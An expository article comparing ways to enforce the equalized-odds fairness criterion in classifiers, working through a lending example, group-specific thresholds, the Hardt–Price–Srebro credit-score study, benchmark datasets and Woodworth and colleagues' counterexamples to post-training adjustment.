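# Enforcing Equalized Odds During or After Training: Thresholds, Reductions, Lagrangian Constraints and Adversarial Debiasing Compared

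## Equal error rates and the ways to enforce them

Equalized odds is a statistical fairness criterion for classifiers, models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or detain someone. A classifier satisfies it when it makes mistakes at the same rates for every demographic group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named the criterion and introduced a weaker version called equal opportunity, along with a method for imposing either one on a trained model. Many later papers proposed enforcing the criterion during training instead, and researchers still disagree about whether that has any advantage.

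### Two groups and two error rates

In a simple example, a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two groups, A and B. In each group, half the applicants would repay a loan and half would default. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters who get one. The lender's model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in group A, and a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3 in group B.

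Each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, the lender turns away 100 of the 500 repayers and lends to 100 of the 500 defaulters. That makes 200 mistakes, an error rate of 0.20. In group B, it turns away 200 repayers and lends to 150 defaulters, an error rate of 0.35.

Equalized odds requires both rates to match across the groups. Hardt and colleagues define it as a form of independence: once the true outcome is known, group membership carries no further information about the prediction. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for an approval and G for the group. For yes-or-no decisions the definition comes down to two equations:

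Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The equation with Y = 1 compares true positive rates, and the one with Y = 0 compares false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the equation with Y = 1, so repayers must have the same chance of a loan in either group, but defaulters' chances may differ between groups.

The lender fails both tests. Its true positive rates differ by 0.2 and its false positive rates by 0.1. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two, 0.2. Cruz and Hardt (2023) measure violations this way in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, and when there are more than two groups, they use the pair with the largest gap.

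Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose a lending model approves repayers at a rate of 0.8 and defaulters at a rate of 0.2 in one group, and at rates of 0.7 and 0.1 in the other. If half of the second group repays, the model makes errors on 20% of each group, but both approval rates are still 0.1 lower in the second group.

Anyone who has the decisions, the true outcomes and the group labels can check whether error rates are equal across groups without seeing the model. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and acknowledge that two systems that work in quite different ways, one of them perhaps objectionable, can have the same error rates. In lending, even calculating these rates is hard, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

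### Scores, thresholds and what a lender can reach with them

Most models produce a score, and the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. If the lender lowers the threshold, it approves more repayers and more defaulters, so the true and false positive rates both rise. The ROC curve plots this pair of rates, with the false positive rate first, for every threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. The lender is currently at (0.2, 0.8) on A's curve and at (0.3, 0.6) on B's.

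No threshold for B gives A's pair of rates. To lower B's false positive rate to 0.2, the lender would have to raise the threshold, and a higher threshold cannot lift the true positive rate above 0.6. Suppose also that 0.35 is the lowest error any threshold gives in B. Half of each group repays, so equal rates give both groups the same error, and A's error must also be at least 0.35. Avoiding this limit requires a score that better separates B's repayers from its defaulters, and much of the debate about training-time methods is about whether they can find one.

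A randomized classifier decides some cases partly by chance, which lets the lender reach points below a group's ROC curve as well as on it. Suppose the lender uses a lottery to refuse one in four of the applicants in A it would have approved. A's true positive rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the same as B's, which satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because A's false positive rate has fallen to 0.15 while B's is 0.3. The error rate in A rises from 0.20 to 0.275, two people in A with identical files can get different answers, and nobody in B is better off. The lender could achieve equal opportunity without the lottery by raising A's threshold until the true positive rate fell to 0.6, and would normally approve fewer defaulters than with the lottery. Equalized odds can require some randomness, as Hardt and colleagues point out, because it has to match two rates at once.

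Few lenders would insist on a gap of exactly zero. A relaxed constraint allows any gap up to a chosen size, which Cruz and Hardt write as r. At r = 0.1, the lender could leave its false positive rates alone, because they already differ by only 0.1, but would need to bring its true positive rates within 0.1 of each other. Loosening the constraint never lowers the best achievable accuracy, at least on the data used for fitting, so a method allowed a gap of 0.1 will tend to score higher on accuracy than one held to zero.

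That is why studies usually plot error and gap together. Suppose the lender's present model has an overall error of 0.275 and a gap of 0.2, and there are two alternatives, one with an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.05, the other with an error of 0.31 and a gap of 0.10. The lender can discard the second alternative because the first has both a lower error and a smaller gap. To choose between the remaining two models, it has to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. The models left after all such comparisons make up the Pareto frontier.

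### What the criterion permits and what it conflicts with

Before 2016 the usual criterion was demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The running example comes close to it, with approval rates of 50% in A and 45% in B, even though a repayer in B is twice as likely as one in A to be turned away. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity, both of which they trace to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, it can rule out a perfect model. If the example were changed so that 70% of A and 50% of B would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, but demographic parity would force it either to refuse people who would repay or to lend to people who would not.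 Equalized odds allows the perfect lender, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups.

Equalized odds conflicts with calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, about 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 repay. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers calibration alongside two balance conditions, which extend equalized odds from decisions to scores. One requires repayers to have the same average score in each group, and the other requires the same of defaulters. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of positives. They also proved that a score can be nearly calibrated and nearly balanced only if the data lie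 near one of these two exceptions.

The original lender is an exception because half of each group repays, but the altered lender is not. If both of its groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, equalized odds holds exactly, yet about 90% of approved applicants in A repay, compared with 80% in B. Approved applicants are therefore more likely to repay if they are in A, and a loan officer who noticed this would have a reason to treat the two groups differently.

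*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) attributes this conflict to the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the classifier does. It argues that once error rates are equal, a decision maker can remove the remaining conflict by adjusting the stakes of the classification. A lender would presumably do this by changing the consequences of an approval or refusal rather than the model. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports less hopeful results from four standard datasets. Existing fairness interventions moved unfairness from one metric to another without lowering the total, whereas better accuracy did lower it.

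Some researchers would measure error rates but not constrain them. Cruz and Hardt describe this view as treating error rates as "a diagnostic, not a locus of intervention". The lottery in group A shows why someone might hold it, since it equalized an error rate by refusing people who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues answer that the constraint shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the decision maker, who then has a motive to collect better information. This seems right for a lender that can improve its score for B. If the lender can't, the constraint harms A's repayers without helping B's.

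### Before, during or after training

A lender that decides to enforce equal error rates has to choose whether to do it during or after training, and the choice depends a good deal on what the lender controls.

Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some applicants more weight or altering features that stand in for group membership. The lender needs the raw data with group labels and must train a new model on the changed data, but can use any ordinary training algorithm. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that these changes can destroy legitimate predictive patterns, and that the methods often lack strong guarantees about how much they reduce accuracy.

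In-processing changes the training procedure. The lender adds a constraint or a penalty to the training objective so that the model is optimized for both accuracy and equal error rates. This requires the data, the group labels and control of the training code, and many of the methods work only with particular kinds of model. Reweighting the data can be either pre-processing or in-processing. It counts as pre-processing if the lender fixes the weights once, before training, and as in-processing if the procedure repeatedly trains the model, measures the gap in error rates between groups and recomputes the weights.

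Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how the lender uses its output, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. To choose the thresholds, the lender needs a sample with scores, true outcomes and group labels. After that, as Hardt and colleagues stress, each decision requires only the applicant's score and group, not the underlying features. Post-processing is the only one of the three approaches available to a lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau and so cannot retrain the model. Its drawback is that separate thresholds require the group label at the moment of decision, whereas models produced by pre-processing or in-processing can be group-blind, meaning that they do not take group membership as an input after training.

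Ferrara repeats the common view that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, a view that Cruz and Hardt's experiments contradict.

### The datasets behind the comparisons

Evidence on these methods comes from a few datasets, and two of the most popular have serious faults. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of the Adult dataset and 30 of COMPAS in the studies it covers.

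Adult holds records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset from its source, the Current Population Survey, with the actual incomes, which the public version lacks. They found that the $50,000 threshold was very high, at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Almost nine in ten people in those two groups fall below it, so a model can be right about most of them by always predicting "no". A plain logistic regression reaches 92.7% accuracy on women, against 85% overall.

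Ding and colleagues then changed the income threshold and reran three fairness interventions, one from each stage. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. A study that uses Adult alone may therefore understate how much accuracy is usually lost by enforcing fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that about 7% of the records have missing values, that people tend to under-report income in household surveys, and that the prediction task has little social use.

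The COMPAS dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities scored in 2013 and 2014 with a commercial risk tool of the same name. The news organization ProPublica assembled it to find out whether the tool was biased against Black defendants. The task is to predict who will be arrested again within two years. Unlike in the lending example, a "positive" here is the bad outcome, so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as a risk.

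Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing mistake in the two-year file. ProPublica dropped people it had observed for less than two years unless they had been rearrested. This wrongly kept 998 recidivists in the file and raised the recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake has little effect on the error rates that equalized odds compares. The false positive rate depends only on people who were not rearrested, so it does not change, and the false negative rate barely changes. Predictive values, which matter for calibration, change considerably.

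The labels are a worse problem. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out that the file records rearrest, not reoffending, and that policing differs by neighbourhood and so by race. Equalized odds compares error rates measured against the true outcome. If the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group than for another, a method can equalize the recorded error rates exactly while the real ones still differ, and the data will not show the difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that such files are a poor fit for benchmarking.

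The main replacement for Adult is the American Community Survey, a large annual survey that US residents must answer by law. Ding and colleagues drew five prediction tasks from it: income, employment, public health insurance, change of address and length of commute. In the 2018 data these run from about 620,000 to 3.2 million records, many times the size of Adult, which helps when a study has to estimate two error rates in every group. The income task keeps Adult's $50,000 cut-off so that it can stand in for Adult, though researchers can choose others. Even with this much data, the effect of the same intervention varied widely from state to state, and a model that Ding and colleagues trained in one state could become unpredictably more or less fair in another.

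*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers still commonly rely on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset from the 1970s. As an alternative, it offers a collection of 44 datasets, nearly 60% of which are from the United States.

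## Group-specific thresholds: Hardt, Price and Srebro on credit scores

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues produces a "derived predictor", a rule that depends only on the model's output (a yes-or-no decision or a score), the applicant's group and, where necessary, a random draw. To design one, the lender needs to know only how often each output occurs among repayers and defaulters in each group, so nobody has to share individual records.

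### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the lender in the running example has its model's decisions but not the scores behind them. A derived predictor is then defined by four probabilities. Let a₁ be the probability that the lender approves an applicant in A whom the model approved, and a₀ the probability that it approves one whom the model refused. Let b₁ and b₀ be the same probabilities for B. If the lender follows the model exactly, a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 0.

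The model approves 80% of A's repayers and refuses 20%, so A's new true positive rate is 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀. The other rates follow in the same way:

A: FPR = 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀, TPR = 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀

B: FPR = 0.3b₁ + 0.7b₀, TPR = 0.6b₁ + 0.4b₀

As a₁ and a₀ vary between 0 and 1, A's pair of rates covers a four-sided region, which Hardt and colleagues call a polytope. Its corners are (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, (0.2, 0.8), where it follows the model, (1, 1), where it approves everyone, and (0.8, 0.2), where it reverses every decision. B's region shares the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), but following the model gives (0.3, 0.6) and reversing it gives (0.7, 0.4). No derived predictor can reach a point outside these regions, and equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so the lender must choose a point where the regions overlap.

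It wants the point in the overlap with the fewest mistakes. The groups are the same size and half of each repays, which makes the overall error

¼ × (2 − 0.6a₁ + 0.6a₀ − 0.3b₁ + 0.3b₀)

This is a linear function of the four probabilities. The two equations that make the rates match are also linear, as are the limits that keep each probability between 0 and 1. Minimizing the function is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly. If the lender considers a bad loan worse than a missed good one, the coefficients change but the problem stays linear.

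This program is small enough to solve by hand. In a group where half repay, the error is ½ × (1 − (TPR − FPR)), so the lender wants the largest possible difference between the two rates. In B that difference equals 0.3 × (b₁ − b₀). It cannot exceed 0.3, and it reaches 0.3 only when b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 0. B therefore stays where it is, at (0.3, 0.6), and A has to come to it:

0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.3

0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.6

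The solution is a₁ = 0.7 and a₀ = 0.2. In group A, the lender keeps a random 70% of the model's approvals and approves a random 20% of its refusals. Of the 500 repayers, the model approved 400 and refused 100. The lender approves 280 of those 400 and 20 of those 100, for a total of 300. Of the 500 defaulters, the model approved 100 and refused 400. The lender approves 70 of those 100 and 80 of those 400, for a total of 150.

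A's error rate rises from 0.20 to 0.35, and the overall error rate rises from 0.275 to 0.35. B gains nothing, since all its applicants get the same answer as before. The lottery among A's refused applicants approves four defaulters for every repayer, and the lender runs it only because B's false positive rate is higher than A's.

### Adjusting scores

A lender that has the scores can use a less crude method than this. It can move along each group's ROC curve by changing that group's threshold. It can also randomly assign applicants in a group to a strict or a lenient threshold, which gives rates on the straight line between the two points on the curve. Hardt and colleagues call the set of all points the lender can reach this way the convex hull of the group's ROC curve. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve, with straight lines bridging any dents.

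Equalized odds requires a point that lies in every group's hull. Fixed thresholds can reach such a point only where the groups' curves meet. The curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone, or they may also meet at a point with far too many false positives. With coin flips, the lender can use any point where the hulls overlap. The upper edge of the overlap follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each false positive rate, so the group that the score predicts worst limits the true positive rate for every group.

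Suppose A's curve lies above B's everywhere. The best common point is still (0.3, 0.6), which the lender can reach with one threshold for B but needs two to reach for A. Say a strict threshold in A would approve 24% of repayers and 2% of defaulters, and a lenient one would approve 96% and 58%. The lender approves everyone above the strict threshold, refuses everyone below the lenient one and flips a fair coin for anyone in between. The true positive rate is then halfway between 0.24 and 0.96, or 0.6, and the false positive rate is halfway between 0.02 and 0.58, or 0.3.

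The error in A is still 0.35, but only 640 of the 1,000 applicants in A now go into a lottery. All of them did when the lender had only yes-or-no decisions. Now the people with the best and worst scores get a definite answer.

Equal opportunity doesn't require randomized decisions if the ROC curves have no jumps. The lender picks a true positive rate, draws a horizontal line at that height and uses the threshold where the line crosses each group's curve. Because the cost has a single minimum, the lender can find the rate with the lowest cost by ternary search. It compares the cost at two rates, discards the end of the range beyond the one with the higher cost, and repeats. Ternary search also finds the best equalized-odds point.

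### Why a perfect score needs no retraining

Hardt and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for leaving training alone. Suppose the score is Bayes-optimal, so that it equals the true probability of repayment given the applicant's group and everything in the file. Then no classifier that satisfies equalized odds can beat the best one derived from the score and group membership, however elaborate its training. To prove this, they take an arbitrary rival and construct a derived predictor that performs identically:

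1. Take any classifier that reads the full file and satisfies equalized odds.
2. Build a substitute that never reads the file. When an applicant with score r in group g arrives, the substitute draws a random file from people in group g who also have score r, and returns the rival's decision on that file. It uses only r and g, so it is a derived predictor.
3. Among people with score r in group g, the substitute and the rival approve the same share on average, because they apply the same rule to files from the same pool.
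4. Everyone in that pool has a repayment probability of exactly r, so nothing else in the file helps to predict who will repay. The rival's approvals therefore contain repayers in the proportion r, and so do the substitute's.
5. It follows that the two approve equal numbers of repayers and of defaulters at every score in every group. Summed over all scores, their true positive rates, false positive rates and errors are the same.

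For instance, suppose 100 people in A have a score of 0.7, and the rival reads their files and approves 40. If the score is Bayes-optimal, we should expect 28 of the 40 to repay and 12 to default, the same as if a lender had chosen the 40 by lottery.

The competing classifier could be the best possible one under equalized odds, so some derived predictor is as good as that classifier. The argument works for any criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, including equal opportunity and demographic parity.

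Step 4 fails when the score is imperfect. People a learned model scores at 0.7 might include some with a true probability of 0.9 and others with 0.5. A rule that uses only the score could not tell them apart, though a classifier that uses their files could. A 2017 counterexample relies on this difference.

The paper does offer a guarantee for imperfect scores. If no mistake costs more than 1, the best equalized-odds predictor derived from a learned score R has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the best possible one. Here d is the conditional Kolmogorov distance between R and the Bayes-optimal score R*:

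d = the largest value, over all groups g, outcomes y and thresholds t, of |Pr(R > t | G = g, Y = y) − Pr(R* > t | G = g, Y = y)|

For each threshold, d compares the share of people above it under the learned score with the share above it under the ideal score. With two groups, this comparison is made separately for repayers in A, defaulters in A, repayers in B and defaulters in B, and d is the largest difference across all four sets and all thresholds. If the learned score puts 62% of B's repayers above some threshold, the ideal score puts 67% above it, and no other difference is as large, then d is 0.05.

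The bound comes from a geometric argument. Swapping one score for the other moves each rate by at most d, so each group still has a reachable point close to the ideal one. Hardt and colleagues show that the groups therefore share a reachable point within 2d of the ideal, and that moving from the ideal to this point adds to the loss at most √2 times the distance moved.

The requirement is fairly weak, since d compares whole distributions and the two scores may differ for individuals. The guarantee is also weak. With d at 0.05, it allows an extra loss of about 0.14, or 14 more mistakes per 100 applicants, which is almost twice the overall increase in loss from equalized odds in the running example. The theorem makes it reasonable to train an accurate model first and adjust it afterwards, but a lender can't use it to check whether its own model is accurate enough, because calculating d requires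 the true probabilities, which the lender doesn't know.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had gathered for a report to Congress. The scores range from 300 to 850. The data cover four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. A person counts as a defaulter if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the following 18 to 24 months.

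Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and at that score about 82% of people did not default. Hardt and colleagues took this as the break-even point. A lender breaks even on 82 repayers and 18 defaulters if each defaulter costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times what it earns on each repayer. The researchers therefore set the cost of a false positive at 82/18 times that of a false negative and calculated the most profitable thresholds under five policies.

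| Policy | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Share approved | 69.8% |

A single threshold for everyone reduced profit very little, but among people who would not have defaulted, it left Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this pattern and reduced profit by 30%, compared with only 7% for equal opportunity.

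Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The ROC curves show that the score predicted default best for white people, who were the majority. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that extra accuracy to turn away white defaulters. Equalized odds forbids this, because white defaulters would then find it harder to get a loan than defaulters in other groups. The lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose defaults are hardest to predict, so it lends more cautiously. As a result, people who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan in all four groups, including the groups the constraint was supposed to help.

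These figures are for the best thresholds when the population's statistics are treated as known, so they leave out any loss from estimating thresholds on a small sample. The default measure also exaggerates the risk on a single loan. Hardt and colleagues put the chance of default on a new loan at around 2% for someone at the cut-off, but used the broader measure because it made the differences between policies easier to see. They had scores but no underlying features, so they could not retrain a model, and the study does not show whether a lender that did so under the same constraint would have kept more or less than 80.2% of its profit.

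### Making one group worse off

The running example ends with equal error rates because the lender made A worse off. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, connect this to the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, which they trace to the philosopher Derek Parfit. The objection is that equality can be achieved by bringing the better-off down to the level of the worse-off, which improves no one's life. Changing thresholds cannot make the score more accurate for B, so the lender can match the error rates only by making worse decisions for A.

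In their view, whether this is ever justified depends on whether making one group worse off can benefit another. In their first example, an employer with a fixed number of interviews can offer a place to someone in a disadvantaged group whenever it passes over someone in an advantaged group, and there may be a moral case for doing so. In their second, a hospital makes its diagnoses less accurate for one group of patients, which does nothing for the others.

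The lender resembles the hospital more than the employer. Even if it had a limited amount to lend, the adjustment would cut its loans in A from 500 to 450 and leave B's at 450, so none of the money saved would go to B. Thomsen, of the Danish National Centre for Ethics, thinks the problem goes well beyond equalized odds. He argues that three prominent accounts of fairness are open to objections of this kind, and that harm better explains what is wrong with indirect discrimination by algorithms. Judged by harm, the adjustment looks bad, because 100 fewer repayers and 50 more defaulters in A get loans, while B gains nothing.

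A lender can reduce the harm by relaxing the constraint, and Cruz and Hardt later wrote a linear program for this. With an allowed gap of 0.1, the lender in the example could keep 87% of its approvals in A and approve only 3% of the applicants it had refused. A would then have a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.7. Its error would be 0.25 instead of 0.35, which removes two-thirds of the increase caused by the strict constraint. The constraint could also set a minimum instead of requiring equality. If the lender had to approve at least 70% of repayers in each group, it could leave A's decisions unchanged, but it would have to lower B's threshold if it could not make the score more accurate for B.

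Hardt and colleagues would prefer the lender to improve the score with better features and more data, and recommend their own adjustment only when neither is still an option. They argue that the constraint motivates companies to look for both, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose B made up just 5% of applicants and better data could cut its lowest possible error from 0.35 to 0.25. Without a constraint, the improvement would reduce the lender's overall error by half a percentage point, which may not be worth the expense. Under equalized odds, it would reduce overall error by ten points, because A's error has to match B's.

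The incentive does not help where better data do not exist. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a disease that causes fewer symptoms in one group, which makes it harder to detect in that group with any known method.

### Different thresholds and coin flips

Some people object to group thresholds even without randomization, because the lender holds each group to a different standard. Weerts and colleagues quote a standard formula for the threshold that minimizes expected cost when a score is calibrated and correct decisions cost nothing. It divides the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. With the costs in the credit study, the threshold is 82/(82 + 18), or 0.82. A lender that approved one group at 0.82 and another at 0.70 would be acting as if a bad loan cost 4.6 times as much as a missed good one in the first group, but 2.3 times as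 much in the second. The law forbids group-specific thresholds in some settings.

Separate thresholds can also undo a double standard already in the data. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employer whose managers underrate everyone in one group by about the same amount. With a single cut-off on those ratings, people in that group have to perform better than others to pass. A lower cut-off for the group would correct this, but only because the bias in the example is nearly uniform.

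It can be impossible to tell from the statistics whether an adjustment removes a double standard or creates one. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical lenders whose scores, outcomes and groups have the same joint distribution. The first lender adds group membership, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, to an otherwise neutral measure of creditworthiness, and the adjustment removes it. The second scores people only on wealth, which determines repayment but differs between groups. Here the adjustment introduces group membership by setting a higher threshold for the richer group.

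People generally expect a decision-maker to have reasons, treat identical cases identically and answer for the result. Weerts and colleagues point out that a coin flip undermines all of this, more seriously as the stakes rise. An earlier version of their paper, *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022), considers when people do accept lotteries. They accept one for a military draft, for example, because it guarantees an unbiased procedure, or when they genuinely can't choose between two options. Neither case fits well here, since the lender flips coins only for applicants in A.

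Using two thresholds is partly defensible because chance affects only people whose scores fall between them, and these are supposed to be the uncertain cases. In the credit study, several ranges of scores would have given the same rates, and Hardt and colleagues picked the one containing the fewest people. Weerts and colleagues reply that a poorly calibrated or overfitted model can give a middling score to someone whose case is not uncertain. They add that nothing limits the distance between the thresholds, so in an extreme case the lender could decide a whole group by lottery. In the running example, coin flips already decide the outcome for 64% of A.

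In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi argue that parity criteria such as equalized odds cannot be applications of the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness. Their argument counts against defending the coin as a way of giving people equal chances. Broome's principle concerns the chances of actual individuals, whereas equalized odds concerns group averages. After the lender's adjustment, repayers in both groups have an average chance of 0.6 of getting a loan. In A, some repayers are certain to get one, some have an even chance and some have no chance. In B, everyone's chance is either one or zero.

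### Controlling several criteria at once

ROC hulls can also be used to combine fairness criteria. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, added demographic parity and predictive parity to the two conditions of equalized odds. Predictive parity requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in every group, which is part of what calibration requires. All four conditions depend only on each group's base rate and its true and false positive rates. Jiang and Dobriban therefore first choose a point in each group's hull, then construct a classifier that achieves it.

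Predictive parity complicates the first step because it compares ratios of rates and so isn't linear. They fix a target for the share of approved applicants who repay and require every group to be close to it. This makes the constraint linear, so a linear program can find the best points for that target. They repeat this for a grid of targets and keep the result with the lowest loss. They then set thresholds for each group and randomly change as few of the resulting decisions as possible to make the rates match the chosen points.

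They tested the method on COMPAS with two groups and on the American Community Survey income task with five, allowing a gap of up to 0.05 on each criterion. Averaged over 50 random seeds, accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on COMPAS and from 0.79 to 0.69 on the income task. The method randomly changed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the income task. The gap in predictive parity was 0.07 on both datasets, slightly over the limit but within the variation between runs. Choosing the rates using the test data, which is impossible in practice, gave accuracies of 0.62 and 0.69, so most of the loss comes from the constraints and the base model rather than from errors in fitting.

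Equalized odds accounts for little of that loss. When Jiang and Dobriban ran an existing post-processing method for equalized odds alone, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on each dataset, though on COMPAS the true positive rates still differed by 0.09. That method left large gaps in predictive parity, 0.14 on COMPAS and 0.33 on the income task, and closing them lowers accuracy substantially. Closing them also widened another gap on the income task: the share of refused applicants who were wrongly refused originally differed between groups by 0.08, but by 0.23 under the four constraints. When Jiang and Dobriban constrained this rate as well as predictive parity and equal opportunity, with a looser limit of 0.10, accuracy dropped to 0.57.

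Jiang and Dobriban say that Hardt and colleagues limited the rates they could reach by treating decision-flipping and threshold search separately. This is true of the version for yes-or-no predictions, which can only reach rates within a four-sided region. The version for scores already covers the whole hull, so Jiang and Dobriban's newer method offers no better points for equalized odds alone. Their method can also randomize the decision for anyone in a group, whatever their score, and they suggest that future work confine the randomization to part of the population.

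## A counterexample to adjusting after training: Woodworth and colleagues

Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender with a Bayes-optimal score loses nothing by adjusting it after training, but most lenders have less informative scores. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases where the most accurate model of its kind becomes useless once the lender equalizes its error rates, even though an accurate classifier with equal error rates exists. They concluded that the equal-error-rate constraint has to be part of training.

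### When group membership is the best predictor

Their first example has a single yes-or-no feature besides group membership. In lending, this could be whether an applicant has a clean payment record. Half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, since nine in ten repayers belong to A and nine in ten defaulters to B. The record matches it 80% of the time: 80% of repayers have a clean record, and 20% of defaulters do. Given the outcome, record and group are independent, so these last two percentages are the same in A and B. Out of 1,000 applicants:

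| Group | Record | Repayers | Defaulters | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| A | Not clean | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| B | Clean | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| B | Not clean | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

Suppose the lender trains a classifier on 0-1 loss, which counts 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. The most accurate classifier follows the majority in each row. Most people repay in both rows for A, and most default in both rows for B, so it approves all of A and refuses all of B. Its error is only 0.1, but the record makes no difference to anyone's decision. The true and false positive rates are both 1 in A and both 0 in B, the largest possible equalized-odds gap.

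Now the lender tries to repair this classifier using only its decisions and the group labels. Since everyone in the same group has the same decision, the lender can only approve a random share of each group. Within each group, this approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Equalized odds requires the share, p, to be the same in both groups, so the error is ½ × (1 − p) + ½ × p, which is 0.5 for any p.

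Yet the lender could approve everyone with a clean record. That gives a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly, with an error of 0.2. The gap can be much larger, because the construction works whenever group membership mispredicts the outcome with probability ε below ¼ and the record does so with probability 2ε. At ε = 0.01, the fair rule has an error of 0.02, while the repaired classifier still has an error of 0.5.

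### Keeping the score

The last column of the table is the Bayes-optimal score. A lender that kept this score could set a threshold of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, which would approve exactly the applicants with clean records. This is the same fair rule as before, with an error of 0.2 and no lottery. By the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a lower error. Post-processing failed earlier because the lender had turned scores of 0.97 and 0.69 into the same "yes", and no later adjustment could separate them.

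Each decision depends only on the applicant's record, even though the lender turns away people in A who have a 69% chance of repaying and lends to people in B who have a 31% chance.

A real-valued output isn't always enough, though. Support vector machines train on hinge loss, which codes the outcome as +1 or −1 and equals 1 minus the product of outcome and output, or zero if that is negative. In this example, the output with the lowest hinge loss is +1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, so thresholds can't separate people within either group. Woodworth and colleagues calculate that correcting this output gives a hinge loss of 1, compared with 0.4 for the rule based on records. They acknowledge that the problem disappears if the lender first trains an unrestricted model to the optimum on squared loss or any other strictly convex loss.

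Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, treat the example as a reason to post-process scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. That seems the right lesson, since the example is a strong argument against discarding the score but a weak one against group-specific thresholds.

### When the model is too simple

The paper's other example is harder to dismiss because post-processing fails even with squared loss. The applicants are the same, with X = 1 for a clean record and G = 1 for membership of A. The lender fits a linear score, w₁X + w₂G + b, but limits |w₁| + |w₂| to 0.3. Limiting the size of weights is a common way to protect against overfitting.

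Group membership is the better predictor, so the best score under this limit gives it all the available weight. The result is 0.3G + 0.35, which is 0.65 for everyone in A and 0.35 for everyone in B. Thresholds again have nothing to work with, and the best corrected score is a constant 0.5, with a squared loss of 0.25. The score 0.3X + 0.35 obeys the same limit, satisfies equalized odds and has a squared loss of 0.1825. (The formula printed in the paper gives 0.2425, apparently because of a sign error.)

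Much the same happens if the lender may use only one feature. The best score is then 0.8G + 0.1, which is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. This score is perfectly calibrated within groups, since 90% of A and 10% of B repay, but it is useless for equalizing error rates. The fair alternative, 0.6X + 0.2, has a squared loss of 0.16.
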